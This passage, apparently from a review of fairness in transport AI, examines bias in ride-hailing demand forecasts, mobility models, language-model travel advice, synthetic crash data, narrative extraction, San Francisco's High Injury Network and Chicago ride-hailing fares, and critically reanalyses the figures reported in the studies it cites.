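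When predicting frequent ride-hailing, logistic regression had a false-negative rate 62.4 percentage points higher for rural residents than for urban ones. The network's gap was 14.5 points. The network was also more accurate (94.5 per cent, compared with 77.7), so a large part of the regression's gap probably arose because that model was too simple for the data.

To narrow the gaps, the researchers changed the quantity that training minimises:

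loss = (1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × |correlation between predicted probability and group|

The correlation is calculated only over people who truly have the outcome. If the model gives urban ride-hailing users higher probabilities than rural ones, the correlation is large and the loss goes up. With λ at 0.2, the network's gap fell to 4.8 points and its accuracy to 90.6 per cent. Its share of wrong predictions rose from 5.5 to 9.4 per cent, an increase of about 70 per cent. Logistic regression lost only 1.1 points of accuracy, and its gap went from 62.4 to −6.4 points, so it now missed urban users slightly more often than rural ones.

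On data from a 2018–19 Chicago survey, a neural network predicted whether people commute by car with 91.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 81.3 per cent for a regression, but it had a larger racial gap in its errors. The network's false-negative rate was 8.7 percentage points higher for non-white commuters than for white ones, while the regression's was 2.8 points higher. When the network was trained to reduce this gap, with the setting λ at 0.6, the gap fell to 3.3 points and accuracy to 86.7 per cent. It was still more accurate than the regression, at a similar gap. Closing the gap almost completely reduced the network's accuracy to 82.7 per cent.

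The penalty did not work reliably for every group. Without it, the network's gap between disabled and other commuters was 3.8 points. At three increasing values of λ, the gap was 4.6, −2.3 and 1.9 points, which looks like noise. In the national data, narrowing the gap for one trait sometimes widened it for another.

*Fair Models for Impartial Policies* compared three remedies on a travel survey, used to predict walking and cycling, and on a trip planner's records from Beijing. The most consistent was a form of reweighting that evens out how often each group has the outcome in the training data, instead of matching population totals. It reduced accuracy by less than 1 per cent. Another remedy, which changes how the model is trained, slightly narrowed the gap between groups in how often the model correctly identified people who walk or cycle. But the gap in how often it predicted walking or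 cycling for each group grew by 364 per cent. In Beijing the same remedy narrowed both gaps by more than half, partly because the model predicted the outcome less often for everyone, which would lead a planner to underestimate demand.

### Ride-hailing demand in Chicago

*Fairness-enhancing deep learning for ride-hailing demand prediction* used hourly trip counts from November 2018 to December 2019 in 175 one-kilometre squares. Most residents were Black in 73 of the squares. Conv-LSTM, a standard neural network for map data, underestimated demand in those squares by an average of 35.0 per cent and overestimated it elsewhere by 1.1 per cent, a gap of 36.1 percentage points.

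The researchers then penalised any link between a square's percentage error and its share of Black residents. The gap fell to 8.4 points, almost entirely because the underestimate in mostly Black squares shrank to 5.2 per cent. The average error across the city rose only from 6.36 to 6.37 trips. They also built a network that draws more on neighbouring squares with similar populations. Its gap was 27.2 points without the penalty and 11.1 with it.

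The results varied widely between networks. When the researchers penalised the link with low income instead of race, Conv-LSTM's racial gap fell to 0.2 points, but the new network's was still 20.7 points.

Conv-LSTM, a neural network, had an overall error 11 per cent lower than ARIMA's, but its error in mostly Black squares was a third higher. ARIMA, an older method that extrapolates each square's own past demand, had an average error of 1.36 trips in mostly Black squares and 11.31 elsewhere. Conv-LSTM's errors were 1.81 and 9.61.

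*Mitigating Spatial Disparity in Urban Prediction Using Residual-Aware Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks* (Zhuang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method intended to narrow such gaps without giving the model information about race. During training, the method uses each zone's errors to adjust how strongly its forecast draws on its neighbours, and penalises the model when neighbouring zones have similar errors. Black and white Chicagoans mostly live in different parts of the city, so breaking up clusters of error should also weaken the link between error and race. The researchers tested three versions of the method on each of four graph neural networks, using ride-hailing trips from late 2019. An index of the link between error and race fell in all 12 tests, by 47 per cent on average.

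Their headline result, a 48 per cent improvement in fairness for 9 per cent more error, somewhat overstates the gain. The 48 per cent is an average of three measures, including Moran's I, an index of clustering that is zero when neighbouring errors are unrelated. In several tests the index fell below zero, meaning neighbouring zones tended to have opposite errors, and the researchers counted this as further improvement. For example, they counted a change from 0.182 to −0.135 as a 174 per cent reduction. If the aim is to get close to zero, the average improvement in Moran's I is about 54 per cent instead of 80, and the overall improvement is about 40 per cent instead of 48.

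### Bike-share, taxi and traffic forecasts

Several demand studies score fairness by comparing predicted trips per resident in advantaged and disadvantaged areas. This is a form of demographic parity, and a perfect forecast can score badly on it. *FairDRL-ST* (Zhao, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports the score for the recorded trips themselves, with lower scores counting as fairer. In New York taxi data from early 2015 it was 114.8, so a forecast with no errors would have scored the same. An ordinary neural network with an average error of 4.81 trips scored 73.5, and a model trained to shrink the difference scored 10.6.

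Equal predictions per resident also do not guarantee equal accuracy. Zhao and Luo, who penalised unequal predicted demand, cut this kind of score from 1.93 to 1.14 for new bike-share stations in New York. In a smaller test with 16 stations, their model's average error (in normalised units) was 0.343 at the six high-income stations and 1.113 at the ten they classed as low-income. Five of those ten had no income record, and their error averaged 1.586. The other five averaged 0.64, so the gap between rich and poor areas may be much smaller than it first appears, but 16 stations are too few to settle this.

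It is also unclear whether Zhao and Luo's penalty raises or lowers average error. They report a change of 2.2 per cent, but they write in one passage that adding the penalty raises the error and in another that removing it does.

There is less evidence on other forecasts. In *FairMobi-Net*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023) added a fairness term to a model of movement between census tracts in four US cities and reported high accuracy across different kinds of area. *FairTP* (2024) is designed to keep traffic forecasts fair over longer periods as well as from moment to moment. On two datasets, it improved fairness while accuracy stayed the same or rose.

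Audits that compare crash-risk forecasts by race or income are hard to find. *Beta Distribution Learning for Reliable Roadway Crash Risk Assessment* (2025) acknowledges that under-reporting in some areas could lead its model to perpetuate inequities, and proposes that experts investigate places where the model is uncertain. This could help where records are sparse. But if police consistently record half the crashes in a district, the model may make wrong predictions there with high confidence, and detecting the error would require a second source of crash data.

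### Models that generate trips

Some models estimate the number of trips between every pair of areas in a city. *Comparing Fairness of Generative Mobility Models* (Wang, McFarland and colleagues, 2024) tested four of them on more than 35 million New York taxi records from 2016. The gravity model assumes that trips between two areas rise with their populations and fall with distance. The radiation model replaces distance with the number of opportunities closer to the traveller than the destination is. Non-linear gravity uses a neural network instead of the gravity formula, and Deep Gravity adds details of each area, such as its shops and schools.

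The researchers measured accuracy as the overlap between generated and real trips, where 1 is a perfect match. They measured fairness by comparing how accuracy was distributed in the most and least socially vulnerable areas. A difference of zero means the two distributions are identical.

| Model | Overlap with real trips | Difference between areas |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Gravity | 0.41 | 4.10 |
| Non-linear gravity | 0.36 | 3.34 |
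| Gravity | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Radiation | 0.24 | 0.97 |

The most accurate of the four models was the least fair and the plain gravity model was the fairest, but the trade-off between accuracy and fairness is not simple. The radiation model was the least accurate and still less fair than plain gravity. Non-linear gravity was barely more accurate than plain gravity, yet its difference between areas was more than five times as large.

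Wang and colleagues suspect that Deep Gravity suffers from incomplete map data on shops and services in poorer areas. The missing data can explain only a small part of the result, because non-linear gravity doesn't use that data and was almost as unequal. The measure also doesn't show which areas the models got wrong more often.

### Choosing whose data to collect

Kumar and colleagues, who found the 5.5-point gap between White and Black phone users in Texas, also tested a remedy that leaves the model alone and changes whose data the developer collects. They assume that a developer acquires data on 1,000 people at a time. After each batch, she retrains the model, measures its accuracy for each group and uses the results to decide whom to add next. Each person in group g gets a weight proportional to

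[accuracy for g × (people already sampled from g + 1)]^(−β)

With β at zero, everyone is equally likely to be chosen next. A higher β makes selection more likely for people in groups that the model predicts poorly or has seen little of. Suppose accuracy is 0.5 for a group with 399 people in the dataset and 0.4 for one with 99. Multiplying accuracy by group size gives about 200 and 40, so with β at 1 a person in the second group is about five times as likely to be chosen. With β at 100, the next person almost always comes from the group with the lowest product. Groups therefore end up with similar numbers of people in the dataset, whatever their share of the population, as long as the pool doesn't run out.

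The researchers tried this in Tarrant County, using the graph-based model from their audit and a transformer, another type of neural network. They added up the differences in accuracy between all pairs of the four largest racial and ethnic groups. In early batches, the rule cut this total by up to 50 per cent for the graph-based model and 30 per cent for the transformer. It also reduced accuracy slightly, but this loss had disappeared by the fourth batch. By the end, the reductions in the total were 37 and 8 per cent. In the graph-based model, accuracy rose from 46.4 to 48.1 per cent for the Black group and from 45.0 to 47.4 for the Asian group, and fell from 52.6 to 52.3 for the White group.

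The groups in this experiment are clusters of users who moved around in similar ways, not people of known race. The researchers sorted users into four clusters and forced the clusters' sizes to match the groups' shares of the population in the census. Kumar and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the White and Hispanic clusters had the highest accuracy, as in the statewide audit. But those are also the largest groups in Texas, and a model would tend to do better on large clusters even if they had nothing to do with race.

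The rule is also hard to apply in practice. It requires the developer to know someone's group before acquiring their data, but the clusters come from that same data, so the developer would have to guess the group from something else, such as a home area. The experiment is good evidence that sampling more people with rare movement patterns helps the model predict their movements, but much weaker evidence that it would narrow racial gaps.

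### Whether the gaps show biased data

A model's error rates can differ between two groups even when the groups are equal in size and the data contain no recording errors. Zheng and colleagues showed this with simulated travellers whose outcome depended on an input such as income, not on group membership. The false-negative rate was still higher for the group with lower incomes, and the gap grew as income and group became more closely linked.

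Suppose 70 per cent of richer people and 30 per cent of poorer people use ride-hailing often, whatever their race. The most accurate model that uses only income predicts frequent use for every richer person and no poorer person. In a group of 100 with 80 richer members, it identifies 56 of the 62 frequent users and misses 10 per cent. In a group of 100 with 20 richer members, it identifies 14 of 38 and misses 63 per cent. More records of the same kind would not close this gap, but an input that distinguished frequent users among poorer people could.

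Low demand also makes percentage errors larger. If trips arrive at random, even a perfect forecast will typically miss by about 2 trips (50 per cent) in a square that averages 4 trips an hour, and by about 10 trips (10 per cent) in a square that averages 100. In Chicago, Conv-LSTM's average error was five times as large outside the mostly Black squares as inside them, but its percentage underestimate was concentrated inside them. An auditor could therefore find worse forecasts in either group, depending on the metric.

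Another problem with the percentage metric in the Chicago study is that it leaves out hours without trips, because they would mean dividing by zero. Suppose a square averages half a trip an hour and the model correctly forecasts 0.5 every hour. Every hour that counts has at least one trip, so the forecast always looks at least 50 per cent too low, and the average underestimate is 56 per cent. For a square that averages 20 trips an hour, correct forecasts look about 6 per cent too high. Correct forecasts would therefore produce a gap of about 60 percentage points between the two squares, in the same direction as the measured gap. This problem affects squares with fewer than about 1.5 trips an hour, so its importance in Chicago depends on how many of the mostly Black squares were that quiet. If many were, the penalty may have pushed forecasts there above the true average.

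Some people's travel is also harder to predict. An office worker who goes to the same building every weekday is easier to forecast than a hospital cleaner whose shifts change each week. In Dallas and Houston, Kumar and colleagues' model was often more accurate in the suburbs than in the centre. They attribute this to dense areas having many destinations close together. They list different movement patterns and uneven data as possible causes of the racial gap, but their audit does not separate the effects of the two.

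When the sampling experiment made the cluster sizes more similar, the gap between the White and Black clusters in the graph-based model shrank from 6.2 to 4.2 points. This suggests that about a third of the gap came from having fewer people to learn from. The rest could reflect less regular travel, fewer recorded visits per person or a model that suits some movement patterns better than others.

### Whether fairness costs accuracy

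Narrowing a gap sometimes made forecasts worse overall and sometimes barely changed them. The taxi result in the table comes from an existing method that Zhao and colleagues compared with their own.

| Source | Prediction and remedy | Gap | Accuracy or average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Frequent ride-hailing use, penalty on the network | 14.5 → 4.8 points | 94.5 → 90.6% correct |
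| *Fairness-enhancing deep learning* | Hourly ride-hailing demand, penalty on Conv-LSTM | 36.1 → 8.4 points | 6.36 → 6.37 trips |
| Zhao and colleagues | Taxi demand, penalty on unequal trips per resident | 88.2 → 10.6 | 4.54 → 4.85 trips |
| Kumar and colleagues | Next place visited, sampling rule | 25.2 → 15.8 points (all pairs) | 50.1 → 50.5% correct |

Whether a remedy reduces accuracy depends largely on what it tries to equalise. If recorded demand per resident differs between areas, a model that predicts equal demand has to depart from the records, which makes it less accurate against them. Accuracy and fairness can improve together when the remedy equalises error, because a perfect forecast has no error for any group. This is especially so if the developer adds data or inputs that help the model predict the group with the larger errors.

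A penalty alone adds no information, so it cannot bring the prediction loss on the training data below the lowest level the model could reach without it. It can still reduce the error on new data, because it may stop the model from fitting noise. Training a large network also rarely finds the single best solution, and among the many that are almost equally accurate, some are fairer than others. Zhuang and colleagues give this explanation for the cases where both measures improved. Small gains could also be due to chance. The Chicago figures for Conv-LSTM are averages over only three training runs, so a difference of 0.01 trips means little.

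The choice of error measure can determine whether accuracy appears to fall. In Zhuang and colleagues' 12 tests, the average percentage error rose every time, by between 4 and 25 per cent, but the average error in trips fell in four tests, by up to 7 per cent. In those four tests, a company that cares about the total number of misplaced cars might see an improvement, while a planner concerned with neighbourhoods that have few trips would see a loss.

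An overall average also doesn't show which groups' forecasts got worse. A gap can close only because forecasts get worse for the better-served group, which helps nobody. That did not happen in the Texas experiment, where the groups with less accurate forecasts gained much more accuracy than the White group lost. Zhuang and colleagues' index measures only how closely errors follow race, so it could improve even if forecasts for Black neighbourhoods did not.

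## Language models and synthetic transport data

The models in the previous section forecast trips from records of earlier trips. Generative models produce new text or records that resemble their training data. Some are language models, which are trained on large collections of text, and travellers already use them for advice on routes and safety. Researchers use generative models to create artificial travel diaries and crash records, and they use language models to extract variables from police officers' written accounts of crashes.

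### Advice to travellers

A language model can inherit sampling bias because people write far more about some journeys than others. It can also inherit societal bias because accurate accounts of travel describe an unequal world. It can add measurement bias by using a user's identity as a proxy for her circumstances. For example, a model that treats a Black user as having no car will give her poor advice if she has one.

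Rafe and Das (2026), in *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?*, tested whether language models' advice changes with the person asking. They wrote 12 personas that varied in age, gender, race and urban or rural home, and had each ask about four topics. In one query, a 16-year-old Hispanic girl who lives near the Texas border and gets around on foot or by sharing lifts asks how to drive in heavy rain or fog. The researchers sent each combination of persona and topic 30 times to each of four models (Mistral Nemo, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite), for a total of 5,760 queries. Two other language models scored every answer from 0 to 4 on eight features: caution, risks, equity language, technical detail, practical steps, hedging, local detail and costs.

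To compare two personas, the researchers matched each answer to one persona with an answer to the other, choosing the pairing that made the scores as similar as possible overall. The distance between the personas, called the Wasserstein-2 distance, is

distance = √(average over matched pairs of the sum of squared score differences)

The dispersion index is the average distance over all 66 pairs of personas. It would be about 2 if matched answers differed by 0.7 points on every feature.

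| Topic | Average index | Range across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Congestion pricing | 1.96 | 1.73–2.20 |
| Public transport reliability | 1.72 | 1.52–1.94 |
| Cycling and walking safety | 1.66 | 1.45–2.05 |
| Driving in bad weather | 1.46 | 1.33–1.56 |

Readers have to calculate most of these figures from the paper's approximate values and their stated errors. The paper's main claim, that contested topics produce up to 1.6 times as much variation as weather advice, is based on the approximate values. With the direct values, variation on pricing is about 1.3 times that on weather.

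Some of this dispersion is due to chance. Two batches of 30 answers to the same persona would also differ, so the index would be above zero even if the persona had no effect on the answers. Rafe and Das do not report how large the index would be in that case. The figure for pricing could also be higher because answers on that topic vary more from one reply to the next, even for a single persona.

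The average scores show more clearly what changed. Answers to an urban, nonbinary teenager from a minority scored 0.42 points above average on equity language, and answers to an urban White teenage girl scored 0.26 below. But the two scoring models' ratings of equity language barely agreed (0.13 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Their ratings agreed somewhat better on local detail, where five of the six rural personas scored above average and five of the six urban ones below. Among the urban personas, the three from minorities averaged −0.31 on local detail and the three White ones −0.08. Race may matter too, but these personas also differed in age, gender and other details.

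Different advice is not necessarily unfair. Someone in a village without a bus needs different advice about a congestion charge from someone who lives beside a metro station. The scores describe what an answer contains but do not measure whether it is correct or useful to the person asking. A test for unfair treatment would change only the race or gender in the question, keep the place and means of travel the same, and have experts judge the answers.

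### Artificial travel data

Real trip records are often private or expensive, which is one reason to generate artificial ones. *A Gentle Introduction and Tutorial on Deep Generative Models in Transportation Research* (Choi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) explains that training aims to bring a generator's output as close as possible to the true distribution of the data. Since nobody has that distribution, the training dataset stands in for it. In the first section's notation, the generator learns the distribution of R among cases with S = 1. Suppose two districts make the same number of trips, but a dataset has 900 trips from one and 100 from the other. A perfect generator used to create a million trips will produce 900,000 from the first district and 100,000 from the second, so the artificial data have the same sampling bias as the original.

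A generator can also misrepresent a small group whose trips are in the data. In *Towards Inclusive Mobility Modeling*, Wang, He and Zhou (2026) used 1.5 million bike-share trips from Jersey City, 0.9 per cent of which were made by riders aged 65 and over. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, and a Markov chain, which picks each next station according to how often riders went there from the current one. The table compares the models' output with older riders' real trips.

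| Generator and training data | Trip length | Spread of places visited |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain, all riders | +4.5% | +15.0% |
| Markov chain, older riders only | −2.0% | −22.9% |
| Language model, all riders | −12.5% | −19.2% |
| Language model, older riders only | +18.4% | −5.7% |

Training only on older riders made the Markov chain's trip lengths more accurate. It made the spread of places less accurate, probably because 14,394 trips are too few to cover every route. The language model did better on spread but worse on trip length. Each sequence in the data follows one bike, which different people may have ridden, so the study cannot show how well either model reproduces an individual's routine.

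A language model can also describe travel without any trip records, using only what it learned from text. Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs Know Your Neighborhood?* (2026) for 8,756 neighbourhoods in and around Atlanta, Los Angeles, Miami and San Francisco. They gave language models each neighbourhood's income, racial make-up, car ownership, density and similar facts, and asked them to rate residents' travel as low, medium or high for that city on eight measures, such as how far residents ranged from their usual places.

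Guessing would be right 33.3 per cent of the time. The best language model for each city and measure was right 43.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 58.0 per cent for the best conventional models, which had trained on travel data from other neighbourhoods. The language models did little better than guessing on the variety of routes people took.

The researchers also asked the models whether each trait increased or decreased travel, and compared the answers with a regression on the real data. Gemma 3 27B, the most accurate language model on most measures, often gave a trait the same direction of effect in every city and for every measure. Such fixed assumptions add bias because they can persist where local data differ. The paper also reports uneven treatment of traits that mark protected groups.

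The benchmark has its own gaps because its "real" travel data came from phones that Cuebiq tracked in 2021. Den Nijs and colleagues found that the amount of data a phone produces varies with its owner's neighbourhood, so a language model could be marked wrong for describing people missing from the phone data. The models tested, which include GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

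*SimBench* (2025), which tests how well language models simulate human behaviour in general, found that the models simulated specific demographic groups less well than whole populations. Scores dropped by 4.5 points for groups defined by income or social standing and by 1.2 points for those defined by gender. The benchmark used the questions that groups answer most differently, so the usual drop is probably smaller. *Generating Individual Travel Diaries Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a language model's travel diaries were about as realistic as those from classical models fitted to a household survey. The paper does not show whether the diaries' accuracy varies between demographic groups.

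### Artificial crash records

Synthetic crash records can match the real totals and still misrepresent the crashes. For example, if a state has 100 fatal crashes at night, a generator could produce 100 synthetic ones that describe different kinds of crashes from those that occurred.

| | Rural, unlit | Rural, lit | Urban, unlit | Urban, lit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
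| Artificial records | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Both sets have 50 rural crashes and 50 crashes on unlit roads, but 80 per cent of the real rural crashes happened on unlit roads, compared with 50 per cent of the artificial ones. An engineer with only the artificial records would underestimate the need for lighting on rural roads. Such dependencies between variables are called the data's conditional structure.

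Rafe and Das tested three generators on 110,001 US fatal crashes from 2020, 2023 and 2024. All three were classical methods, so the results do not show how well a language model would do. The first, a Gaussian copula, reproduces each variable's distribution and the rank correlations between variables. The second, a chain of decision trees, fills in a record one variable at a time, predicting each from those before it. The third added random noise to real records, to check that the test would accept nearly real data.

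The test measures how much real and artificial records from the same year differ, then shuffles the labels "real" and "artificial" many times to see how often chance produces a difference at least as large. A low p-value means that a difference of that size would rarely arise by chance.

| Generator | All variables | Weather | Light | Rural or urban | Worst injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
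| Gaussian copula | 0.105 | 0.130 | 0.930 | 0.580 | 0.250 |
| Real records plus noise | 0.825 | 0.800 | 0.380 | 0.470 | 0.160 |

The decision trees failed every test because they produced too many records with the most common values. This adds a sampling bias, since unusual crashes become rarer than in the original data. Simply comparing totals for single variables would also have revealed the problem, because the generator's totals were off by 13 to 35 per cent.

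The copula's totals were almost exactly right, but Rafe and Das treat its result for all variables together as a borderline sign that it distorts combinations of variables. This is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten.

The tests are "conditional" only on the year of the crash. Only the test on all variables together could detect the lighting error in the example, and the four single-variable tests would miss it. The 13 variables include nothing about victims' race or income, so the tests cannot show whether a generator misrepresents particular racial or income groups. Under-reporting matters little here because nearly all fatal crashes reach police records, but police records of minor crashes have gaps, which a generator trained on them would reproduce.

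The paper also combines the dispersion of advice, the quality of the copula's records and a survey of attitudes to AI into a single risk index. The index's risk categories are too unstable to use, because on average 75 per cent of model-topic combinations changed category when the researchers varied the weights. The index also ranks bad-weather driving as the riskiest topic, even though advice on that topic had the lowest dispersion and the other two components are the same for every topic.

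### Extracting facts from police narratives

Officers fill in coded fields on a crash report, such as the weather and the type of collision, and also write a short narrative. A language model can extract further codes from the narrative, which could correct measurement bias in the fields. But these codes still have the sampling bias of police records and depend on what each officer chose to write. The model can also add errors by misreading the text or by leaving a field blank more often for some kinds of crash than others.

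Bharati, Khatri and Bharati (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding*, had six models code fatal crashes in Arkansas from written narratives and compared the results with the official codes for 4,194 crashes. The models coded six fields and had to answer "unknown" when the narrative did not give enough information. For comparison, the researchers wrote simple keyword rules, such as one that coded a crash as involving a cyclist if the narrative mentioned a bicycle.

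| Method | Matches official code | Cohen's kappa | Fields given a code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common code every time | 76.5% | 0.000 | 100% |
| Keyword rules | 57.1% | 0.264 | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 High | 38.5% | 0.275 | 43.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 28.0% | 0.237 | 29.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.7% | 0.098 | 25.1% |

Kappa is 0 when a method matches the official codes no more often than expected by chance, and 1 when it always matches. The keyword rules scored about as high as GPT-5.5 High, the best of the six models, and beat or nearly matched each of the other five.

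"Unknown" counted as a mismatch whenever the official record had a code, so this result does not show that the models are bad at reading the narratives. When the models gave a code, it matched the official one 88 to 95 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5 High matched 97.5 per cent of the codes for whether a pedestrian or cyclist was involved, but only 0.6 per cent of those for light conditions, for which all six models nearly always answered "unknown". The narratives average 35 words and may often leave out light conditions, which officers record in a separate field. The keyword rules also assumed that there was no work zone unless the narrative mentioned one, which is usually right.

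The set-up may also have limited the models' performance. Each chat contained a whole year of narratives, about 500, and each model ran once. The official codes can be wrong too, so a mismatch is not always the model's error.

Crash narratives can reveal large gaps in the coded fields. In *Estimating Uncoded Crash Factors with Tabular Foundation and System One Models*, Rafe and Das (2026) processed about 230,000 Texas narratives with Jev, a model that answers set questions about a text with probabilities. After correcting its answers against human judgements, they estimated that narratives mention phone use in 15,074 injury or fatal crashes from 2017 to 2025, compared with only 7,340 recorded in the coded field. A separate sample read by people gave a similar estimate of 16,211.

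The phone-use field also appears to miss more in some places than others. In Harris and El Paso counties, about 3 in every 1,000 crashes had phone use in the narrative but not in the field, compared with about 7 to 10 in Bexar, Tarrant, Denton and Smith. Some of this difference could reflect how often drivers use phones or how much officers write. The narratives were the poorer source for seat belts. An unbelted person appeared in the narratives of 9,617 crashes and in the coded field for 57,657, even though the field covers only drivers. Replacing the fields with narrative codes would therefore improve some variables and worsen others.

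Even a search that finds nearly every relevant narrative can recover only what officers wrote. *Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026) used keywords and Jev to search 5.0 million Texas crash narratives for pregnancies, which no coded field records. The method confirmed 5,333 crashes whose narratives mentioned a pregnancy, about 98 per cent of an estimated 5,467. Yet the narratives documented only 2.6 to 3.1 per cent of the pregnant drivers expected in crashes based on birth statistics. The odds that a narrative mentioned a pregnancy were about 22 times higher if the driver was hurt, so a safety office that relied on narratives would miss most pregnant drivers in minor crashes.

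Three things have to happen before a fact reaches the extracted data:

P(fact extracted) = P(police record the crash) × P(officer writes the fact) × P(model finds it)

A better model can only find more of the cases that police reports mention. Suppose phone use contributes to 100 crashes in each of two districts, police record 80 in one and 40 in the other, and officers mention the phone in half of their reports on these crashes. A perfect model will find 40 cases in the first district and 20 in the second. Finding the unrecorded crashes requires another source, such as hospital records.

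## How predictions shape prices, services and later data

A prediction affects people only through a decision rule, such as "repair the street with the most injuries" or "send vehicles where people took trips last week". The same error can be harmless under one rule and harmful under another. Suppose Mill Road has 12 severe injuries per mile and Station Road has 30, and the records miss a quarter of the injuries, either on both streets or only on Mill Road.

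| Rule | Complete records | Quarter missing on both | Quarter missing on Mill Road only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the worst street | Station Road | Station Road | Station Road |
| Fund streets with at least 10 per mile | Both | Station Road | Station Road |
| Divide the money in proportion to injuries | 29% to Mill Road | 29% to Mill Road | 23% to Mill Road |

The missing records make no difference under the first rule. Under the second, Mill Road loses all its funding. Under the third, it loses some funding, but only if its records are worse than Station Road's.

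### Safety spending and the cut-off

Cities that use a high-injury network to direct safety money follow a rule of the second kind. According to the San Francisco Department of Public Health's *Vision Zero High Injury Network* (2022), analysts divided the city's streets into overlapping sections at least a quarter of a mile long. For each section, they divided the number of people killed or severely injured from 2017 to 2021 by its length. They included sections with at least 10 per mile in the network, which contains 12 per cent of the city's street miles and 68 per cent of its severe and fatal injuries. A panel of city agencies chose the cut-off from a range of options.

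| Cut-off (killed or severely injured per mile) | Share of these injuries | Share of street miles |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9% | under 1% |
| 30 | 19% | 1% |
| 20 | 38% | 4% |
| 10 | 70% | 13% |
| 5 | 88% | 25% |

A section of median length (0.30 miles) reaches the cut-off with exactly three injuries in five years, so one missing record can exclude it. Of the 2,627 severe and fatal injuries, 23 per cent appeared only in hospital records. If injuries occur at random, a section that averages three every five years will fall short 42 per cent of the time even with complete records, and 59 per cent of the time with 23 per cent of its injuries missing. A section that averages 12 will almost always qualify either way, so the missing records mainly affect borderline streets. They also affect cyclists more than pedestrians, since 37 per cent of cyclists' injuries appeared only in hospital records, compared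 with 13 per cent of pedestrians'.

If a city spends its safety budget only on its high injury network, a street just below the cut-off gets nothing. San Francisco also does safety work on streets outside its network, according to *The New High Injury Network Map Helps Guide Us* (2026) from SFMTA, the city's transport agency.

The San Francisco Department of Public Health warns that the network does not predict risk or assess whether a street is dangerous. But a city that uses it to choose next year's projects assumes that injuries will keep happening in the same places. This assumption held up fairly well from January to September 2022, when 74 per cent of traffic deaths occurred on the network.

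### What changed when San Francisco added hospital data

San Francisco first used its linked police and hospital records to draw its High Injury Network in 2017. SFMTA's *2017 High Injury Network Update* (2017) reports 1,494 severe and fatal injuries for 2013–2015 in the linked records, compared with 722 in police data alone. Of the 772 additional injuries, 411 were missing from police records, and a net 361 came from correcting the severity officers had recorded (567 upgrades minus 206 downgrades).

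The new network was almost the same length as the old one, but about a third of its streets had not been in the old network. It contained 77 per cent of severe and fatal pedestrian injuries from 2013–2015, compared with 65 per cent for the old network. For cyclists, the figures were 71 and 60 per cent.

This comparison favours the new network because the city used the same injuries to draw it. The old network used police records from 2007 to 2012, so 2013–2015 was a test on later years. When the health department checked the 2017 network against injuries from 2017–2021, the network contained only 58 per cent of the severe and fatal ones. That is no better than the old network's result on later years, although the pandemic changed where people travelled, and successful repairs would also have lowered the figure. The city also changed its method in 2017, replacing separate maps for pedestrians,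 cyclists and vehicles with a single ranking. These figures therefore do not show that hospital data made the network better at locating future injuries.

It is also unclear whether the hospital data moved money towards disadvantaged areas. Ferrier (2018), writing for the Vision Zero Network, a US road-safety group, reports that 51 per cent of the 2017 network was in "Communities of Concern", but does not give the share for 2015.

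### Ride-hailing fares in Chicago

Ride-hailing companies use predictions of demand and travel time to set fares. Pandey and Caliskan (2020), in *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms*, studied 100.7 million trips that companies reported to the city of Chicago between November 2018 and September 2019. About 68 million remained after they removed shared rides and incomplete records. The data did not identify riders, so they calculated the average fare per mile for trips starting or ending in each census tract and compared tracts with different populations.

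For each trait, they divided the tracts into two groups at a threshold, such as 20 per cent non-white. They calculated Cohen's d, the difference between the groups' average fares, divided by the standard deviation. They repeated this at many thresholds and took a weighted average. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. In the table, a positive number means fares per mile were higher where more residents had the trait.

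| Trait of residents | Trips starting in the tract | Trips ending in the tract |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Below the poverty line | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Older than 40 | −0.66 | −0.69 |
| High-school education or less | −0.24 | −0.15 (not significant) |

Fares were somewhat higher in tracts with more non-white or poor residents, but the link with age was more than twice as strong. Taxi fares had no significant link with race or poverty. Because the study compares tracts, it cannot show that a Black rider paid more than a white rider for the same trip. Its significance test also treated neighbouring tracts as independent, so the results are less certain than the reported p-values suggest.

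Differences in trip speed and length could explain much of the fare gap. Slow trips cost more per mile because the fare includes a charge for time, and short trips cost more per mile if there is a fixed or minimum charge. Pandey and Caliskan found that trips ending in tracts with more non-white or poor residents took longer per mile, with effect sizes of 0.31 and 0.25, almost the same as those for fares. They acknowledge that trip duration may explain the fare gap, but did not adjust fares for it.

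Too few drivers could also have raised prices, either because drivers avoided some neighbourhoods or because bonuses drew them elsewhere. The researchers could not test this because the city publishes data on completed trips, not on requests or the positions of free drivers. Demand alone does not explain the gap, since these tracts had fewer trips relative to their area. Time of day is another possible cause, because the averages combine all hours. *Chicago Ridehail Charts*, updated in September 2026, shows that rush-hour fares are higher than time and distance alone would predict. Residents who mostly use ride-hailing to commute downtown would therefore pay more on average.

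### Later studies of Chicago fares

Later work does not settle the question. *If I Tap It, Will They Come?* also examined fairness in a large ride-hailing dataset, but it shares an author, Caliskan, with the first study, so it is not an independent replication.

Dang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers' Earning and Work Patterns*, found what looks like the opposite pattern. In 2023, trips starting in the Far Southwest Side cost passengers about $73 per hour of driving, compared with $95 in the centre. The South Side and Far Southeast Side were also cheaper than other regions, and these differences had been much smaller in 2019. (A figure caption in the same paper gives about $30 for the far southern regions, which does not match the text.)

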